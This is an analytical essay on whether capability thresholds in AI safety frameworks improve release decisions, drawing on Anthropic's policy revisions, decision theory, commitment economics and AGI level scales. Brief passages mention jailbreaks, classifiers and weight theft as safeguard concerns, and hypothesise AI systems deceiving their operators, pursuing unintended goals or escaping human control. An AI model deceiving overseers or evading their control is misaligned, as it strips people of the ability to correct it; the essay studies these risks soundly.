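# Do capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks change decisions or only rename them?

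## What capability thresholds are and what they are for

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, named in advance, at which a developer says a model will need more safeguards or scrutiny. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other companies have published frameworks built around thresholds for abilities like helping someone make a biological weapon or automating AI research. People disagree about whether thresholds improve decisions. A company might do as well by measuring particular harms and estimating risk directly, in which case the threshold would only label a decision that other evidence had already settled. The question became more pressing on November 10, 2026, when Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this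 on what it expects of future models, and said it was still "evaluating the implications". There are few outside checks on such declarations. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that most of what the public knows about AI's risks comes from the AI companies, and that the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves.

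The practice goes back to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed that developers write down, among other things, which dangerous abilities would make it unsafe to go on scaling (training ever more capable models), which protections they rely on until then, how they will catch early warning signs, and whether they are prepared to pause if protections fall behind. Anthropic published the first such policy that September. Sixteen companies agreed to do something similar at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a policy, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of those policies. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

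Each company uses its own terms. Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) for abilities at which a model may pose severe risk without safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. Anthropic first used AI Safety Levels (ASLs) for tiers of models together with their safeguards, and later for tiers of safeguards alone. The schemes all use if-then commitments, which are promises made in advance that if a model reaches a stated ability, the company will take stated measures.

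### From a threat to the risk that remains

Each threshold is part of a chain with six links: a threat model, the threshold itself, an evaluation, a declaration, safeguards and residual risk. The fullest worked example, about a novice who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon, is in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment primer by Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea.

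A threat model is a specific account of who or what could cause harm with a model, and by what steps. In the one considered here, someone with the right expertise could make certain weapons on a fairly modest budget, without especially hard-to-get materials. Few people have that expertise, and fewer still would want to use it this way. But an expert might be able to coach a novice remotely by exchanging pictures and answering questions, and a model that could do the same would make that coaching available to every user, including terrorists. Karnofsky describes a novice with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant experience. The threat also depends on conditions outside the model. With tight enough restrictions on DNA synthesis, for instance, even expert advice might not enable the novice to make a weapon.

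The threshold marks where on this path the model's ability becomes dangerous. Karnofsky places it where the model's advice would give the novice a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Companies tend to describe the same idea as uplift, which is how much more likely or able someone is to cause a harm with the model than without it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, sets the threshold at systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds.

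Thresholds suit only some dangers. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of doing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion. He also required that the safeguards be hard to build. If a fix is quick and cheap, a developer can apply it as soon as the risk looks somewhat plausible, so there is no use in promising to apply it later.

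An evaluation tests whether the model has the ability. In the ideal test, evaluators would give novices the model, basic equipment and a search engine, tell them to make the weapon, and see whether they do better than a control group without the model. Nobody can responsibly run that experiment, so evaluators use substitutes. They can give participants similarly difficult laboratory work with a pathogen that does not spread between people. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model over chat, learn where novices get stuck, and turn the transcripts into automated questions. When Karnofsky wrote the primer, they most often just quizzed the model on chemistry and biology.

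A model that fails a quiz is unlikely to be an effective coach, but one that passes may still be little help at the laboratory bench. Even a failure can mislead if the testers did not try hard, since better prompts, further training or extra tools may bring out an ability that a quick test misses. The uncertainty about what a pass means mattered little while models were failing. Karnofsky proposed "limit evals" for when they started to pass. These are the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so, such as having the model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model passed these, no practical test would remain, and Karnofsky argued that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability.

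Someone, usually the company itself, then has to declare whether the model has crossed the threshold. This is a judgment, because test scores rarely settle the matter. The company may conclude that the model has the ability, or only that it cannot rule the ability out. Because the tests are easier than the real task, it may also leave a buffer and introduce safeguards once a model comes near the threshold. Anthropic (2026), explaining the third version of its policy, wrote that it had taken this kind of precaution where it was unsure whether its models had passed a threshold.

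Safeguards are measures that lower the risk. The novice could get the model's knowledge by asking for it or by stealing the model, and developers have to block both routes. To block dangerous requests, they train models to refuse, limit who has access, and run classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. They also have testers attempt jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get a model to break its rules. To prevent theft, they protect the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the refusal training. In Karnofsky's version of the commitment, a developer that cannot yet block both routes should not deploy or even store a model with the threshold ability. Anthropic's current plan for its novice threshold includes classifiers at least as robust as its first generation,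 exemptions for trusted users, bounties for people who report jailbreaks, and controls against theft.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, in this case the chance that the novice still succeeds by using a new jailbreak or a stolen copy of the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes two decisions in sequence. Crossing a capability threshold triggers a closer inquiry. A separate judgment about whether the residual risk is acceptable then determines whether the company may deploy the model or train it further. A model can therefore be well over a capability threshold and still be deployed.

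Developers can judge whether a risk is acceptable against a fixed baseline, such as the tools people had in 2023, or by marginal risk, which is the risk a developer adds given the models that others already offer. A fixed baseline can put a careful company at a disadvantage when its rivals release similar models with weaker protections. Using marginal risk avoids that problem but allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". Ten developers might each conclude, correctly, that their own model adds very little to what a novice can already find, while the novice's chances of success rise with every release.

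Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has also required the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall risk from its models. This moves some way toward continuous risk assessment, in which a developer repeatedly uses all the evidence to estimate residual risk, whether or not a model has reached a named level.

### Four kinds of threshold

A developer could also base thresholds on things other than capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes four kinds of threshold, which differ in how close they are to the harm.

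A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. A company or regulator might require a full evaluation of any model trained with more than a set number of operations. The number is easy to measure, and more computation has generally meant more ability. But better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computation. The Forum recommends compute thresholds at most as a first filter.

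A capability threshold concerns what a model can do. The Forum's example is a system that can give clear instructions for synthesizing a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

An outcome threshold starts with a catastrophe and works back to the scenarios that would lead to it. Meta's framework names outcomes such as the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill. It then lists scenarios that would lead to those outcomes, such as small groups being able to reliably carry out complex laboratory procedures. Meta assesses whether its model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios, so the result depends partly on what other tools are available.

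A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm itself, whatever ability causes it. Aviation regulators set one when they specify an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. For the novice with a chatbot, the equivalent might be a ceiling on the yearly probability of an attack that kills more than a given number of people. Aviation regulators can draw on operating data and a good understanding of how aircraft fail, but AI developers have no comparable history. When developers put numbers on catastrophic risk, they often rely on expert estimates.

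The Forum regards capability thresholds as an effective compromise because they are closer to the harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk. It represents companies that already use them, so its preference carries limited weight as independent evidence. Its reasoning is fair, though, since evaluators can at least test some of what a model does today.

### The original aims

Anthropic's February 2026 explanation lists four hopes behind its first policy. One was that the policy would force the company to build safeguards in time. If a model cannot launch without them, everyone who wants the launch has a reason to get them finished. This effect should begin well before any model reaches the threshold, and there is some sign that it did. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its safety and security teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable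 chance of meeting the ASL-3 standard when the models arrived.

Anthropic also wanted the practice to spread, in what it called a race to the top. Within months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks.

Thresholds were also meant to help people agree about danger. Karnofsky saw if-then commitments as a compromise between people who expect dangerous abilities soon and people who expect them much later or never. The first group gets a promise of safeguards that it expects to take effect soon, while the second agrees to little more than running some tests. Anthropic also planned to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to press other companies and governments to act.

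The last aim was to prepare for regulation. METR presented voluntary policies as a testbed for later rules, and Karnofsky thought voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low. Anthropic expected some later safeguards, such as making its models robust against misuse by states, to be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve, and hoped governments would be ready to help by then.

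Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build stronger safeguards and encouraged imitators. It produced much less agreement about the danger than the company had hoped, and government action came slowly. These results are less surprising given that even a rather vague threshold can spur a company's own staff, as long as managers take it seriously. Outsiders need to be able to check that a threshold has been crossed if the company wants to persuade a rival or a legislature.

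### Five tests of a threshold

For a threshold to work, someone has to be able to judge that a model has crossed it before harm occurs, and early enough to build the safeguards. Both testing and building are slow. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk and found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

Two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, because phrases like "significantly help" leave a lot of room for interpretation. Anthropic estimated that, for its models of July 2026, the acceleration of AI progress was less than the doubling that its automated-research threshold requires. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called a crossing plausible, although most of the relevant researchers on both sides leaned toward thinking it had not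 happened. Some disagreement near a threshold is normal and tolerable, but it becomes serious when the range of uncertainty is so wide that models pass through it before anyone reaches a verdict.

A threshold changes a decision if it leads a company to act differently, such as by delaying a release, adding a classifier or tightening security. The company may act early, as with the hiring at Anthropic, so a lack of action on the day of crossing does not prove that the threshold had no effect. The strongest action used to be a halt. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described a commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the company's ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. In February 2026, the company dropped its pledge to pause in favor of more flexible responses, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to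 avoid slowing development*.

A threshold's definition should not change merely because models are approaching it, since the purpose of promising in advance is to commit the company before it sees what keeping the promise would require. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. These revisions are not damning in themselves. Karnofsky described the early thresholds as educated guesses that companies would refine, and a developer that learns its threat model was wrong ought to change the threshold. A change is suspicious when nothing explains it better than that a model was about to reach the threshold.

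If a company knew how likely a novice was to end up with a weapon after working with the safeguarded model, it could base its decision on that probability, and it would hardly matter whether the model had passed a named capability level. No company has a precise estimate of that probability, so a threshold might still be useful as a proxy that evaluators can test, or as a deadline for having the safeguards ready. A skeptic could reply that a company can run the same tests and set the same deadlines without naming a level.

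## The argument that a threshold adds nothing to measuring harm

The skeptic's case against thresholds, the relabeling argument, runs as follows:

1. What matters in deciding how to release a model is how much harm to expect from it.
2. A threshold takes a continuous body of evidence and sorts it into "crossed" and "not crossed".
3. Throwing away detail cannot improve the decision of someone who reasons perfectly.
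4. So the label is at best harmless.

### Expected harm and lost detail

Expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's badness multiplied by its probability. Regulators in other industries rarely rely on that sum alone. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) found in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that many set separate limits for accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill several. US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. But these refinements do little to support the case for capability thresholds. A developer can give extra weight to mass deaths or to vulnerable people while still working from estimates of harm, whereas a description of what a model can do contains no such weights.

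A model's abilities are also only one cause of harm. Others include how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes capability thresholds as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies that set thresholds without estimating risk may set them at different levels of risk for different abilities, and so spend too much on one danger and too little on another. OpenAI's framework, for example, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition. The skeptic has good reason to say that harm is what matters.

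The claim about lost detail rests on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) compares sources of information, such as two tests of the same model. If the results of test B can be produced from those of test A by merging some answers or adding random noise, without looking at the model again, then a person who sees A will do at least as well on average as a person who sees B, whatever decision they face and whatever they care about. The person with A can always produce B's results and do what the other person would do. Conversely, if A is at least as useful as B for every possible decision, then B's results can be produced from A's in this way. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) adds that if there are only two possibilities, such as a dangerous model and a harmless one, the tests can be compared by how well they avoid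 two kinds of error, missing a dangerous model and flagging a harmless one.

The label "crossed" is a degraded version of the evidence behind it, so the theorem applies. But the theorem covers only a single person who reasons without mistakes or effort and whose knowledge does not affect how anyone else behaves. When others can react to what a person knows, knowing more can leave that person worse off. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a defender whose AI adviser can prove to an attacker that the defender is strong. The adviser will offer the proof whenever it can, so an attacker who sees no proof concludes that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. On average, the defender does worse than with no adviser. The adviser could prevent this by committing in advance to say nothing informative.

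### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has a new model with a 30 percent chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model does 100 units of harm if the developer releases it without safeguards, and a harmless one does none. Safeguards cost 10 units and remove 80 percent of the harm. The developer also has a test that catches 90 percent of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears 80 percent of harmless ones (its specificity).

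Releasing the model without safeguards loses 30 units on average. Always adding safeguards loses 16, made up of 10 for the safeguards and 6 for the 30 percent chance of 20 units of harm. Adding them only when the test flags the model loses 12.5. Out of 100 such models, 30 are dangerous, and the test flags 27 of them along with 14 of the 70 harmless ones. Safeguards for these 41 models lose 410 units. The 27 dangerous models with safeguards do 20 units of harm each, or 540, and the 3 that the test missed do 100 each, or 300. The total for the 100 models is 1,250 units.

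If the developer announces that every flagged model has "crossed the threshold", a model that tests positive still has a 27 in 41 chance, or about 66 percent, of being dangerous, and the average loss is still 12.5.

Relying on the label can even increase a developer's average loss. Suppose the test gives scores, and some flagged models fall in a borderline range that contains 19 percent of harmless models but only 1 percent of dangerous ones. A developer that looks at the scores can release the borderline models without safeguards, which lowers its average loss to about 11.4. If it looks only at the label, it has to treat borderline models like clear cases, and its average loss stays at 12.5.

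Sorting models into two groups can still work, because the developer has only two options here. Safeguards cost 10 units and would save 80 if the model is dangerous, so they are worth adding whenever the chance of danger is above 12.5 percent. Someone who saw every score and reasoned perfectly would therefore also add safeguards on one side of a line, and a threshold at that line loses nothing. But if safeguards become half as expensive, the best line drops to 6.25 percent, while the threshold in a published policy stays the same.

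The skeptic is right so far, but the result changes when the developer's interests differ from society's. Suppose that competition raises the developer's private cost of safeguards to 60. The safeguards still cost 10, and the other 50 is business the developer would lose to less restrictive rivals, which is no loss to society because the rivals gain it. After a positive test, safeguards would avoid an expected 52.7 units of harm (80 times 27/41). Even a developer that cares about this harm as much as about its own money will skip them, because 52.7 is less than 60. It will also skip them after a negative test, so the test no longer affects its decision, and society loses 30.

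Suppose the developer had publicly promised to add safeguards to any model that the test flags, and that breaking the promise would add 15 to its losses through lost trust and departing staff. Skipping the safeguards would now bring its loss to 67.7 (52.7 plus 15), more than the 60 it would lose by adding them. It therefore adds them, and society's loss returns to 12.5, although nobody has learned anything new about the model. Any penalty above 7.3 would have been enough.

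A developer would make this promise only if it gained more than 3 from having promised, because by its own accounting it loses 33 with the promise and 30 without. Customers and employees might trust it more, or rivals might follow its lead. It might also promise early, before competition increases what it would lose by promising.

A vague definition can undo all this. Suppose the promise covers any model that gives a novice "significant help", and the developer decides which models do. It can then choose not to declare that a model has crossed the threshold. If outsiders have a probability q of showing that it should have done so, the expected penalty is 15q. Once q falls below about 49 percent, the expected penalty is less than 7.3 and the developer skips the safeguards. Society loses 30 again, even though the policy's wording is the same as before.

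The more severe the consequences of declaring that a model has reached a threshold, the stronger a company's incentive not to declare it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that this was part of Anthropic's case for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Reaching the higher thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare them and could have given a misleading picture of the risk. Williams and Freund also say the old promise to pause raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards. Much of the promise's force thus came from the same severe consequence that discouraged the company from declaring a threshold reached.

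### Commitment against later temptation

In the example, the promise helps because the developer's interests differ from society's. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a promise can help even when the interests are the same. A policymaker who understands the economy, wants what the public wants and always does what is best in the circumstances can still do worse than one who follows a fixed rule.

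One of their cases is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. If people were sure that the government would never put up dams and levees there, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build, and the government then puts up the dams and levees. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, society does best to let everyone copy it, but a government that acted on this would discourage the next inventor. Choosing what is best in the moment ignores how people's expectations of that choice affected what they did earlier. It gives the best policy overall only if those expectations had no effect on what people did, or if the effect makes no difference to the outcome.

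When a model is nearly finished but its safeguards are not, and a rival is about to release something similar, the company's best remaining option may be to release the model and improve the safeguards later. If engineers and managers expect the company to do that, they have less reason to finish the safeguards on time. If they instead believe a promise not to release the model until the safeguards are finished, that promise can change how they work many months before release. Even an accurate estimate of harm, if made on release day, comes too late to have this effect.

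The promise must have some force. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or leaves one significantly worse off. The commitment is credible if others believe the actor will follow through. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict and bargaining, showed that limiting one's own options can be an advantage. *Conditional Recall* (2025) cites this result and adds that commitment is valuable only if it is credible.

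Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be simple, so that everyone would notice when a policymaker broke one, and slow to change. They suggested that Congress pass economic rules that would take effect only after two years. AI companies can revise their frameworks much more easily. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, outside observers said it had weakened several commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that no external body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences. The penalty for breaking or rewriting a voluntary promise therefore comes only from employees, customers and critics, and could easily be less than the 7.3 that the example requires.

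A law could provide a firmer penalty, and developers might even want such a law. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models two companies, one that builds a general-purpose AI system and one that adapts it for a particular use. Each decides how much to invest in safety. In some cases, legal minimums make the technology safer and leave both companies better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part, and both would be willing to pay for such a law. But a minimum that is too low can lead the general-purpose developer to cut its own investment, leaving the product less safe than it would have been without regulation. Thresholds that trigger only weak safeguards could have a similar effect if companies came to treat the required minimum as enough.

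### A point to coordinate on

Most of the developer's private cost in the example was business lost to less restrictive rivals. If the rivals added safeguards at the same point, most of that loss would disappear, and a penalty would be much less necessary to make the developer keep its promise. The companies would first have to settle on the same point. Schelling observed that people who need to coordinate without a full agreement often pick an option that stands out, because each expects the others to notice it. A named level stands out more than a figure in a long risk assessment.

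Laboratory experiments show that groups coordinate better when everyone knows where the threshold is. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues studied groups that could obtain a shared benefit only if their members' contributions reached a threshold. Every group that knew the exact threshold succeeded. Groups generally did worse when the threshold was uncertain, and worst when players did not know how likely each possible value was. Under uncertainty, groups did better if members signaled early that they would contribute and shared the burden fairly.

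Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) report a similar result in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. They found that uncertainty about how bad a catastrophe would be does not affect cooperation, but uncertainty about where the tipping point lies can make cooperation collapse. In theory, cooperation should survive a small amount of uncertainty about the location and fail once the uncertainty passes a certain level. Other experiments of this kind suggest that groups still cooperate better with an uncertain threshold than with none.

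These results apply only partly to AI. In the experiments, all the players suffer a large, sudden loss if the group falls short, but there may be no such jump in harm at a capability threshold. If risk rises gradually through the named level, a company that goes slightly past it does only slightly more harm, and its rivals may find it hard to object. The experiments are better evidence of the damage that ambiguity does than of the value of naming a level.

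Anthropic found the capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Because it was unsure whether models had crossed them, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

Companies also need to know how advanced their rivals' AI is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models when firms developing AI would slow down without government intervention, assuming that safety research advances at a fixed pace. A firm can sometimes pause alone and rely on its rival's own wish to avoid disaster. But racing can persist even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI possibly could. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a similar model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make a safe pace harder to sustain. Declarations that an AI model has crossed a threshold could make capabilities less hidden, provided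 that rivals have some reason to believe that a company that makes no declaration has not crossed it.

### Rules, standards and the drink-driving limit

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) examines a similar problem in law. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before people act. A court or agency decides afterward what a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, required. Rules usually take more effort to write, but standards take more effort to use, since people have to work out what is required of them and a court later has to do the same. People are also more likely to act on a rule when they can easily find out how it applies to what they plan to do. But a rule may forbid some harmless conduct and permit some harmful conduct.

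The drink-driving limit shows why a society might want a somewhat arbitrary line. The risk of a crash rises gradually with a driver's blood alcohol, and nothing special happens at 0.08 percent, the limit in most US states. Some people drive worse below the limit than others do above it. If a judge could know exactly how impaired each driver was, the relabeling argument would be right that the limit adds nothing. In practice, a police officer can check in minutes whether a driver is over the limit, and drivers can plan for it before they go out. Many places also have a broader offense of driving while impaired, which covers people who are dangerous below the limit.

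Most capability thresholds do not work this well. Police give breath tests with a standard instrument, and decades of crash data support the limit. By contrast, when a threshold is defined as "significant help" to a novice, the developer largely decides what counts as significant after the model exists. In Kaplow's terms, such a threshold is closer to a standard, even if a company's policy presents it as a rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on a model. This demanding requirement is meant for risk thresholds, but it would suit capability thresholds too.

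Writing a precise rule is worth the effort when it will apply to many cases, as traffic rules apply to millions of drivers. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a rule that makes each case easy to decide saves less effort. The better reason for a precise rule here is that outsiders see little of the developers' evidence. They can check one well-defined test result with far less access and effort than redoing a whole risk assessment would take.

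A level fixed in advance also gives people time to prepare. Developers can watch test scores rise, estimate when a model will reach the level and start on the safeguards before then. But preparing early adds to the loss. If it adds 2 units in the worked example whatever the test shows, following the test loses 14.5, which is still less than the 16 lost by putting safeguards on every model. If it adds more than 3.5, putting safeguards on every model is better than using a threshold.

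### Would a promise about risk do as well?

A developer could instead promise to keep risk below a threshold, which would still bind it in advance but without naming a capability level.

A limit on estimated risk could commit a company about as well as a capability threshold does. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to conclude in hindsight that the risk they have estimated is acceptable. Fixing the limit in advance makes this harder. It also ties the estimate to a decision, so the company cannot simply produce the estimate and carry on as before.

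But a developer then has a reason to lower its risk estimate. Suppose the developer in the worked example had promised to add safeguards whenever the chance of danger was above 12.5 percent. To avoid them, it would have to argue its estimate down from 66 percent, perhaps by claiming that fewer people would attempt an attack or that other defenses work better. If it had tied the promise to the test instead, it would have to explain away a result that others might be able to reproduce. To limit such maneuvering, Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates, or that companies break an attack into stages and ask separate assessors about each one.

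Risk limits can also help people coordinate by giving them a shared standard. Many regulators in different industries and countries use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year, apparently because they copied one another. They agree much less about disasters. The yearly probability they accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. AI companies would also have to agree on how to estimate risk and whether to count the risk from rivals' models. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies take into account the systems they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

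Outsiders would find a promise about risk much harder to check than one about capabilities. They would have to assess the model, its safeguards and the people who might misuse it, and nobody has all of that information. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on malicious actors and society's vulnerabilities.

A promise about risk would probably also give the developer less time to prepare, because future risk depends on attackers and defenses, which are harder to forecast than a test score. But the developer could adopt better or cheaper safeguards as they appeared. A capability threshold with a fixed list of measures can lock the developer into the ones that seemed sensible when it wrote its policy.

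Koessler and colleagues recommended using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace how harm could come about, find the abilities at which the risk would exceed that limit, and set its capability thresholds there. For now it would base decisions mainly on those thresholds, giving risk estimates a more direct role as they became more reliable. Setting capability thresholds this way answers the skeptic's complaint that they have no clear connection to harm.

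A skeptic could accept all this and still see no need for a named level. A developer could instead promise certain safeguards for any model that scores above a published mark on a published test. Outsiders could check this more easily than a claim about "significant help", and it would bind the developer at least as tightly. But the published mark would itself be a capability threshold, even if nobody called it one. A developer can also train a model to do well or badly on a particular test, and a test that was informative one year may be a poor measure of the danger the next. A level described in words can stay in use when tests change, although it gives the developer more room to argue about whether a model has reached it.

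## Levels of AGI and whether any decision depends on them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that is at least as capable as people at most tasks. Several groups have divided the path to it into levels, which are described in words and cover far more than one danger. The best-known scale comes from Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine earlier definitions of AGI and replaces the single endpoint with a series of levels.

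### Percentiles, breadth and autonomy

The scale rates systems on performance (how well they do a task compared with people) and breadth (narrow or general). Level 0 means no AI.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
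| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the chess computer | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

From level 2 up, "Levels of AGI" compares a system with people who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is judged against that of fluent, literate adults. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, though it may do better on some. The chatbots of September 2023 wrote short essays at the Competent level but were Emerging overall.

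A separate scale describes how much of a task people leave to the AI. Its six steps run from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but a developer can choose to give a system less autonomy than its ability allows. Each step adds its own risks, such as misplaced trust in an AI consultant, or misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its operators did not intend) in an autonomous agent.

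Morris and colleagues wanted a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and giving regulators clear criteria. They based their scale on the one for driving automation, which gave people common terms for discussing self-driving cars. Below Expert AGI, they expected most risks to come from what people do with the AI. They thought Expert AGI would probably bring economic disruption and that extreme risks, such as a system deceiving its operators, were most likely to appear at the top two levels. They suggested tying the scale to specific safeguards by adding test items that matched Anthropic's AI Safety Levels.

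"Levels of AGI" attaches no action to any level. It also leaves open how to assign a level, because it gives no list of tasks and no pass mark, although it says the mark would likely be very high and probably short of 100 percent. Suppose a test had 100 tasks and a system matched the median skilled adult on 85 of them. With a pass mark of 80 it would be a Competent AGI, but with a pass mark of 90 it would still be Emerging, so two evaluators who agreed on every result could assign different levels.

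### One model at three levels

AI models' abilities are also very uneven, or "jagged". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, with people on two tests. In a mathematics contest for strong high school students, the model scored 13.2, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the human average of 6.24 and roughly in the top 3 percent. It solved 41 percent of a set of visual puzzles, which is 1.02 standard deviations below the human average of 64.2 percent and roughly in the bottom 16 percent.

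If general intelligence consisted only of what these two tests measure, the model's level would depend on how one combined the results. The model is Expert in mathematics, Emerging in visual reasoning, and Competent on average, at about half a standard deviation above the human average. This is only an illustration, since the two human groups were not equally skilled and the tests cover very little of what a model can do. In the 2026 paper, Morris and colleagues treat the general level as a floor, which would make the model Emerging. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 75 percent of the puzzles and improved slightly at mathematics, so its floor on these two tests would be Competent.

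If a model rose above Emerging by getting better at abstract visual puzzles, a company choosing safeguards would learn little from the change. Better visual reasoning might matter for biological weapons, because the expert in Karnofsky's scenario coaches the novice partly by exchanging pictures, but abstract puzzles would test that skill poorly. Visual reasoning matters much less for finding flaws in software. A model could be superb at finding them and stay at Emerging because it fails the puzzles, while another could rise a level by improving at things no attacker needs.

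The 2026 paper accepts that anyone who followed only the floor could be surprised by a model that became very good at one thing. It still defends general levels as an early warning, because complex attacks usually require a combination of reasoning, coding and knowledge of the field. A rising floor might therefore mean that dangerous abilities are more likely to appear soon. A very uneven system, by contrast, may need people to fill its gaps, which makes it less likely to escape their control. This is plausible, but the paper offers no data on how unevenness relates to actual harm and calls for research on it. Even if the argument is right, a higher floor would give a developer a reason to run specific tests sooner but no basis for choosing which safeguards to build.

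General levels may be more useful for judging broad effects, such as those on employment. Morris and colleagues suggest that systems with uneven abilities will tend to complement workers, who remain better at some parts of the job. Systems with more even abilities might have little effect on employment until they become cheaper than people, and then replace them quickly. A labor ministry might reasonably care about how well a system does the tasks it is worst at.

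### OpenAI's stages and DeepMind's profiles

In July 2024, news outlets reported that OpenAI had its own five-stage scale of AI capability. The Decoder lists the stages as chatbots, reasoners, agents that can take actions, innovators that can make inventions, and AI that can do the work of a whole organization. Managers told employees that the company was close to the second stage. Fortune (2024) asked where AGI and superintelligence would fit on this scale.

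The stages measure different abilities rather than degrees of one ability. An AI that came up with an invention while a person carried out every step would be at the fourth stage without having reached the third. OpenAI's safety commitments depend on its High and Critical thresholds, which concern particular dangers, so a model's stage need not affect its release.

DeepMind's later work has moved from a single level to a profile of scores. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Evaluators would give an AI system and a sample of people the same unpublished tests, then score the system on each faculty by the share of people it outperformed. There are no good tests yet for several faculties, including attention and learning.

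The human comparison group also changed. The 2023 scale compared a system with adults who had the relevant skill, while the 2026 profile uses a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high school education. An AI system could beat the median person in the new sample and still be worse than the median skilled adult. This change is harmless in a research paper, but in a safety policy it could weaken a threshold without changing the percentile in its text.

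Burnell and colleagues do not offer the profile as a basis for release. They write that it cannot replace tests of a system in the setting where people will use it, and that those tests can inform deployment decisions. They also want separate study of a system's tendencies, such as risk-taking, because a profile covers only its capabilities.

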